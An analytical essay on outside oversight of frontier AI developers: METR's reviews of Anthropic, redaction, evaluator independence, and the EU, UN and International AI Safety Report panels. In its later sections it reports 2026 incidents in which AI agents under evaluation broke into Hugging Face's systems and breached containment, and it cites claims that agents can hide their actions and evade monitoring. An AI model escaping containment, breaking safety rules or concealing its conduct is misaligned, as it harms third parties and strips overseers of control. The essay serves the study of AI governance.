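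METR's public criticisms of Anthropic's evidence, shown in the right-hand column, make its agreement in the middle column more informative than that of a reviewer who simply approves each report. But METR did not conclude in any of these reviews that the risk was higher than Anthropic had claimed, so nobody yet knows how either organisation would handle a review that did.

### What METR could see and what it could publish

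METR's access has varied a lot. For the pilot review, it read redacted and unredacted drafts of the report and interviewed Anthropic's staff. For the March review, Anthropic showed METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

Anthropic had a veto over the October review. METR worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called its review "relatively lightweight". It made minor changes after hearing from the company, and wrote that none altered its conclusions. Some examples that influenced METR's judgement appeared in the internal report but not in the public one, so readers with only the public version could not fully check that judgement.

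Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. Instead, it would give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but it can still require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can tell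 readers whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what the redaction covers.

Reviewers can get access to more evidence without the public seeing more of it. In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it had redacted confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. This concern is reasonable, since faster development is one of the dangers METR was there to assess.

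The redactions still make METR's judgement hard to check. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. METR partly made up for the redactions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot evaluate the missing evidence, but they know it exists and how much METR relied on it.

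METR's assessment of four companies was easier to check. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk from AI agents they used internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This statement helps readers judge how much they can rely on the published evidence, and any panel that works with confidential material could include a similar one.

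Redaction can also change how certain a company appears. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was a factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

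Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but readers would have taken it as a fairly confident no when the company considered a yes plausible. A developer may have good reasons to withhold the data behind an estimate, but it can publish its confidence in the estimate without revealing how it does its research.

METR faces the same difficulty when it summarises its own staff's opinions. Brinsa reports that most of those who worked on the assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The word "most" at least shows that METR's team was not unanimous, which "METR believes" would have hidden.

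### Whether METR is independent enough

METR's critics doubt that it can hold Anthropic to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some close personal relationships as conflicts of interest.

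Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This covers the most obvious conflicts but not friendships. Working from Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops also seems to create some operational dependence, though evaluators who stayed outside would see much less. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' independence, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss examiners whose findings it dislikes.

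Evaluators can also become dependent on a company that pays them. Anthropic has arranged for the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company and is paying for them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would help because an evaluator who displeased one company would not lose that company's fees.

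As another safeguard, Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists can form their own views. Those scientists would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they would not have to trust its judgement on difficult questions. They could recognise an evaluator that was too friendly to the company, and other developers could copy safety methods that worked.

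Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' claims is the right aim for now. Most are too general to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An evaluator would therefore do more good by looking for new evidence than by checking a company's argument line by line.

This answers part of Gyges's criticism. If METR publishes its evidence, outsiders can judge its work without knowing who its staff are friends with. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered in the November assessment, so readers had to rely on METR's judgement, which made its independence more important. Publishing evidence also doesn't give METR any power to stop a release.

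### Asking the company's own staff

Anthropic also surveys its employees about what its models can do. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes the models and their safety tests, has a section on an internal survey (Anthropic). The February 2026 risk report also used a survey. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that survey covered 16 people and included a question about the company's capability threshold.

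Employees' views are useful because they work with the models every day, often before anyone outside has access. They may notice that a model that scores well on tests can't manage a long project, or that it can do more than the tests measure. But METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the limited choice of answers, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

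A survey this small can establish very little, just as a short run of clean safety tests cannot rule out a rare failure. Even if the other 15 people had all answered no and Anthropic had chosen them at random, the result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 18% of the relevant staff believing that the model had crossed the threshold. Counting the missing answer as a sixteenth no lowers the figure only to 17%.

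The miscount therefore barely changes the statistics, but it could hide more important evidence. Someone may skip a yes-or-no question because they are busy or because they find it too close to call. In the second case, the missing answer is a sign that the model is near the threshold, which is what the survey was meant to find out.

A company might reasonably go back to employees who gave surprising answers. A threshold is usually a technical definition, and someone who says yes may have had an easier one in mind. But the company has to follow up with everyone, or with a random selection. Suppose six of 16 employees believe that a model has crossed the threshold and ten do not, and that two in each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. The errors cancel out, so the first count of six to ten is correct. If the company then talks only to the six who said yes, the two who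 misread the question change their answers to no. The final count is four to 12, which is less accurate, although every correction was right.

This example assumes that nobody feels pressure. In practice, an employee may suspect that a yes will delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and a manager who asks for an explanation may confirm that suspicion. Many employees also own shares in the company. An employee who changes from yes to no after such a conversation may have understood the question better or may have decided that the argument was not worth having, and the final count is the same in either case.

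METR recommended that the survey use a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers. It also wanted Anthropic to report other signs of progress that might give earlier warning. A company could also reduce the pressure on respondents by having an outside evaluator run the survey and keep their names confidential. The evaluator could follow up on unclear answers from both sides and ask each person what they had seen the model do, since the company would learn more from that than from another yes or no.

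Readers outside Anthropic cannot examine most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment, but METR's table shows what kind of evidence is missing. Anyone who read only Anthropic's summary of the staff survey probably would not have known that an answer was missing. A developer could prevent this by publishing the exact question, the number of people asked, their first answers, any blanks, and the number who changed their minds after a follow-up, none of which would help a competitor build a better model.

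## Public AI panels: the EU, the UN and the International AI Safety Report

METR can study Anthropic's models only because Anthropic lets it. The European Union's panel of outside experts gets its powers from law, but it can use them only through the officials it advises. The United Nations panel and the panel behind the International AI Safety Report write reports for governments and cannot demand anything from a company.

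### Thirty-one votes for an alert

The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the EU panel's 60 experts on 1 June. They advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also send one if a model seems to meet the act's definition of "systemic risk", which brings stricter duties for the developer. The law presumes a model meets this definition if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. After an alert, the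 AI Office can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model and ask for safety measures.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to send an alert. If all 60 members count, an alert needs 31 votes, so 30 worried experts cannot send one. Smaller groups can take lesser steps.

| Support needed | What the members can do |
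|---|---|
| Any member | Start preparing an alert |
| 3 members | Ask for a hearing with outside groups, which the chair may then arrange |
| 20 members | Authorise a request for information from a company |
| 31 members | Send a qualified alert |

An alert needs a majority of all members, so anyone who is ill, busy or undecided counts against it. If only 45 members vote, the required 31 votes amount to 69% of those cast. The European drug committee also needs a majority of all possible votes, but there a missing vote counts against approving the drug and so favours caution.

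The threshold also suits alerts poorly, because an alert means only that there is reason to suspect a risk. If 30 of 60 specialists suspect one, an official could sensibly conclude that there is reason to suspect it, but a tied panel sends no alert. Members may also interpret "reason to suspect" differently. One might vote yes at a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and another only when danger seems more likely than not.

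It is reasonable to require a majority. An alert can lead to an investigation of a company, and the regulation's preamble gives the consequences for the company as the reason for the threshold. The AI Office also has few people to deal with weak alerts. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the office's enforcement powers began on 2 August, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). But the panel could keep the majority rule for alerts and still tell the office when a large minority is concerned. For example, 20 members could send a written concern with no legal effect, and the office could decide whether to look into it.

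### Three readers and 57 other voters

Twenty members of the panel can seek information from a company, but they need a rapporteur, the member in charge of a given task. The Commission appoints rapporteurs in consultation with the panel's chair. The rapporteur has to show that the task would be impossible without the information and that the request is limited to what the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If the Office decides that it is, the Commission can send the company a formal request.

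Only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may see what the company sends back. If the panel based an alert on those documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have read them.

Suppose the 57 members who have not read the documents all start with a 10% suspicion that the model is dangerous. The three readers then report that it is. If readers would raise the alarm 90% of the time about a dangerous model and 20% of the time about a safe one, the probability of danger rises to

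(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

All 57 have heard the same account, so they all arrive at one in three. They then vote the same way, and the alert passes or fails by a huge majority depending on whether they think one in three is enough to justify it. Either way, the count mostly reflects what three people read. Real members would start with different opinions and ask the readers questions, but an alert should still state how many of its supporters had seen the documents.

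The rule is meant to protect trade secrets, which 60 people are more likely to leak than three. The panel could reduce the problem by choosing the three carefully. Their report will be more convincing if one of them initially doubted the suspicions about the model than if all three already shared them.

Collecting evidence this way can also be slow. The AI Office has two weeks to handle the request for information and another two to handle an alert. The company needs time to answer in between, and the panel needs time to discuss and vote. By then, the company may have released a newer model.

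### Voting by silence

The regulation requires the panel's rules of procedure to cover voting, including by a "silence procedure". In a typical silence procedure, the organisers circulate a proposal with a deadline and treat it as accepted if nobody objects in time. This is convenient for getting 60 people in some 30 countries to approve minutes or a work plan, but it is a poor way to record what they think about a dangerous model.

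Suppose 12 members endorse a draft alert, 48 do not reply and nobody objects. The panel sends a unanimous alert if silence counts as consent, but the draft falls 19 votes short if only explicit votes count. The regulation leaves the choice to the rules of procedure. A silence procedure could also produce a unanimous opinion that a developer's safeguards are adequate, even if most members had never opened the file. The panel could prevent both misunderstandings by reporting how many members agreed, objected or did not reply.

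The regulation also has no rule on minority opinions. The panel could add one to its rules of procedure, but to adopt those rules it needs a proposal from its secretariat and the secretariat's agreement, as well as a simple majority of its members. The AI Office, which receives the panel's warnings, runs the secretariat jointly with the Commission's in-house research service, so the office can block a rule on how the panel records dissent.

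The Commission must publish the panel's rules of procedure on its website. The Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, links to the members' declarations but does not mention any rules, so it is unclear whether members who lose a vote can publish their reasons. The Advisory Forum for industry and civil society, which also advises on the AI Act, adopted its rules on 16 November (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

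Until members have a right to a minority opinion, a hearing may be their best way to voice dissent. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing, and the Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. A hearing could bring a neglected danger to public attention without 31 votes. But the chair can decline to arrange one, and members could not use it to reveal confidential documents.

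### Two weeks to act or close the alert

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers against the company. If it decides not to, it closes the alert. It can ask the panel for more information at any time before deciding, and the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives. The regulation sets no limit on these requests, so a reluctant office could take much longer than two weeks.

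The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for company information or turns down a national authority that wants the panel's help. The regulation does not expressly require it to give reasons for closing an alert. It might therefore not have to explain closing an alert from 31 members who suspect that a model is dangerous, even though it must explain refusing 20 members who want to see company documents. The general duty of EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions might apply, but an explicit rule would be safer.

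The public might not hear about a closed alert. The Commission has to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations unless they would disclose business secrets or the EU's strategic interests, but the regulation's list of what it must publish does not include alerts. The FDA's approval of aducanumab was controversial partly because its panel's vote was public. The AI Office would face no such pressure to defend closing an alert that nobody outside had heard of.

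### The EU panel's independence

The regulation is more thorough about conflicts of interest. During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest, including those of close relatives, that might reasonably appear to compromise them. The Commission publishes these declarations, whereas FDA committee members make theirs in confidence.

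The Commission seems to have found these rules difficult to settle. *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that it made significant changes to the draft on conflicts of interest, internal procedures and transparency. The final text still does not specify whether someone who has declared an interest in a company, such as a relative's shares, may vote on an alert about that company's model. The secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest, could address this in the rules of procedure.

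Members have some protection against dismissal. The Commission can remove those who resign or who no longer meet the rules on independence and confidentiality, and it must replace them from a reserve list or through an open call. It could not lawfully dismiss the whole panel just because it wanted different advice, as the US health secretary did with the vaccine committee. But all 60 members began two-year terms in June 2026, and the Commission decides whom to reappoint, so in 2028 it could choose an almost entirely new panel without dismissing anyone.

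The regulation requires panel members to be independent of AI companies, but they may also need some independence from the AI Office. According to 1848.nl's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to a lead scientific post. His name is also on the Commission's list of panel members. Someone with both roles could help the two bodies understand each other, but would be in an awkward position if the panel voted on an alert that the office did not want.

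### The 2026 incidents before the EU panel

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic disclosed similar break-ins by its own models. The EU panel had just held its first meeting, and the Commission's enforcement powers were about to take effect.

On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. They discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI systems that improve themselves. The same day, Virkkunen said that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

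Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the incidents had raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Ten days after the meeting, panel member Maarten Herbosch argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require developers to report future ones.

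A vote on an alert could mix this disagreement about the law with disagreement about the danger. A member might consider an escaped test model very dangerous but vote no because they believe the act does not cover it. One member of the FDA's eteplirsen panel voted no for a similar reason. The EU panel could avoid the confusion by voting first on whether the model is dangerous and then on whether the act applies.

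After the October meeting, the panel suggested some of the questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk wrote. Suggesting questions gave the panel some influence without a vote. It is unclear how many members will see the answers.

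On 23 November the members met in person for the first time. The AI Office told them about its first enforcement actions, and they discussed what to work on, including cyberattacks, manipulation, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting does not mention any qualified alert.

If the panel has sent no alerts, its members may still be worried. The AI Office was already investigating both companies, so an alert would have added little. Alerts are most useful when the office is not acting on a danger, which is also when the panel most needs an explanation if the office closes an alert.

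### A report whose chair settles disputes

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, settles differences over its text and does not need a majority to do so. Advisers who still disagree can have their view recorded in a footnote or an appendix.

Letting the chair settle disputes has an advantage over requiring consensus, because the report can include points that one contributor rejects. The chair can also finish the report on time, which is important when the subject changes every few months.

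But the text then depends a lot on who the chair is. Bengio is well known for warning about the gravest dangers of AI. A reader who finds those warnings exaggerated may suspect that the report leans the same way, even if Bengio settles every dispute fairly. A chair known for dismissing such dangers would attract the opposite suspicion. The chair could answer both kinds of critic by publishing a short list of the disputes that needed a ruling, with the reason for each ruling, and the list need not name anyone.

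It is unclear whether any adviser has used the footnote or the appendix in the editions up to 2026. An edition without a dissenting note would be hard to interpret, because its advisers might have agreed with everything or persuaded the chair to change the text. Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers, so some might also have kept quiet because a footnote could look like a diplomatic protest.

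A report can also mention disagreement in its main text. Readers of a sentence like "experts disagree about how likely this is" learn that there is a dispute somewhere in the field, but not whether the people who wrote the report disagree with each other. Someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both sign that sentence.

### The UN panel's "broad, but not unilateral, agreement"

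The General Assembly appointed the UN panel's 40 members in February 2026 for three-year terms. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. In its preliminary report, published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes its mandate as documenting both scientific consensus and disagreements.

The report describes disagreement among the panel's own members only very briefly. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning that they were not unanimous. No member is expected to endorse every point. The report does not attribute a differing view to any member or give the number who objected to a finding.

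Suppose the report contained 100 findings and each of the 40 members rejected five of them. If the 200 objections were spread evenly, every finding would have two opponents. If they all fell on the same ten findings, half the panel would oppose each of those ten. In both cases, every member would agree with 95% of the report, and "broad agreement" would be a fair description. But a government would want to know if the ten disputed findings were the ones about losing control of AI.

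The report does better with disagreements among researchers in general, especially on the economy. It cites one estimate that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital), and other forecasts that put GDP 5% to 7% higher after the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The report also compares studies of jobs. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, whereas Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

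It identifies what the economists disagree about. In a large forecasting exercise, participants estimated productivity growth under different assumptions about how fast AI would advance. Most of the disagreement remained when they assumed the same speed, so it was mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI. More research on AI's capabilities would therefore not settle much of the disagreement, but better labour statistics might.

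The passages on losing control of AI agents give no comparable range of estimates. According to the report, this risk "grows significantly" as agents gain more autonomy, and reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. Both claims may well be right, but readers cannot tell whether the panel's members think such a loss of control is likely, or how much they disagree.

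### The critics and the panel's defence

Soon after the report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden criticised it in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argued that the report presents a "smoothed broad consensus" although its mandate is to document disagreement. They expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and think much of such a panel's purpose is to make those disagreements visible.

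Their other main complaint is that outsiders cannot check the panel's independence. The report lists its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. It contains no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues also think that the emphasis on the most advanced AI and on catastrophic risk mirrors the research of some prominent members. They do not doubt these members' integrity, but want the panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

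They asked the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions, including what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions. They also wanted it to record its deliberations and set out competing views with the strength of the evidence for each. The panel could do all of this itself, but it would need help from its member states and the UN Secretariat with two further proposals, a standing committee on conflicts of interest and pooled funding that no single government controls.

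The critics have some ties of their own, which they and their publisher disclosed. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article also makes the panel's disclaimer sound slightly worse than it is by quoting the panel as noting that "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote only that no member is expected to endorse every point, so most members might have agreed with everything.

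The panel's best defence is that its mandate concerns disagreement in science, and that its report describes such disagreement where researchers have competing results, as in the section on the economy. The report also lists questions on which the panel "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", which is evidence that the panel was not trying to hide uncertainty. These include whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it helps people without state backing to make biological weapons.

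It also had only about three months to finish the report after first meeting in March, and in that time it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The report has small signs of haste. In the summary, more than 60% of jobs in 2018 are new compared with 1945, while in the main text roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. A panel working at that speed might reasonably postpone a procedure for minority opinions until its first full report.

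The panel has some independence from governments. It states that it had full discretion over the content, and its members have promised not to take instructions from any government. The staff who helped draft the report answered to the panel on matters of substance. Nothing in the report suggests that governments approved its text, whereas they do approve the IPCC's summaries. Members might still have good reason to avoid signing a dissent, because the panel includes Americans, Chinese and a Russian, and journalists could easily report a named dissent as a national position.

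None of this would have stopped the panel from counting objections. Each member could have marked the findings they rejected, and the secretariat could have published the totals without names. With 40 members, a total of eight objections would not identify anyone. This would have taken each member perhaps an hour. It would have worked even for findings with little research behind them, where the members' judgement matters most because readers have few studies to compare.

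### The September brief on OpenAI and Hugging Face

The UN panel published its first thematic brief, about the break-in at Hugging Face, on 21 September. It released an advance, unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief came out sooner than the next annual report would have, but a political timetable can leave members little time to write down where they disagree.

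*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief, offers two interpretations of the incident. The first, which it calls the default, is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The second, which it treats as more serious, is that current training methods can make agents pursue their own goals, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they do.

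Both interpretations could be true, but they call for different responses. If the first explains most of the incident, developers should isolate their tests better and restrict what agents can access. If the second explains most of it, better isolation may work only until agents learn to get around it, and developers would have to change how they train agents. The press release does not report how many members favoured each interpretation or whether anyone rejected the second.

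It quotes two members. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already have methods for managing high-risk systems, but added that these may not be enough for more capable agents. The quotations differ in emphasis but don't contradict each other, so they are not evidence of a dispute.

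The brief does separate what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. It neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. This helps readers avoid the mistake that many made with the IPCC's sea-level table, when they assumed a danger was small because the table gave no number for it. The press release is less careful when it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Some of the 40 members may have found that too strong, but a government official has no way to find out whether any did.

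### The three panels compared

| | EU scientific panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 31 of 60 members for an alert, 20 for an information request | "Broad" agreement, with no stated number | The chair settles differences |
| Dissent | No rule in the regulation, though the rules of procedure could add one | A general disclaimer in the July report, with no count or names | Advisers can use a footnote or an appendix |
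| Interests | Public declarations, and no job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | A promise to take no instructions, but no individual declarations in the July report | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers |
| Duty to respond | The AI Office has two weeks to act or close an alert, with no express duty to give reasons | None stated in the July report | None |

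The three panels also overlap. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and is a member of the EU panel. The UN's July report cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly and lists the 2026 edition twice in its references, under different numbers. It relies on that edition for some of its main points, including the warning that governments that wait for better evidence may act too late. Some overlap is hard to avoid, because few people know the subject well. But a minister who hears the same warning from all three panels should not treat it as three independent judgements.
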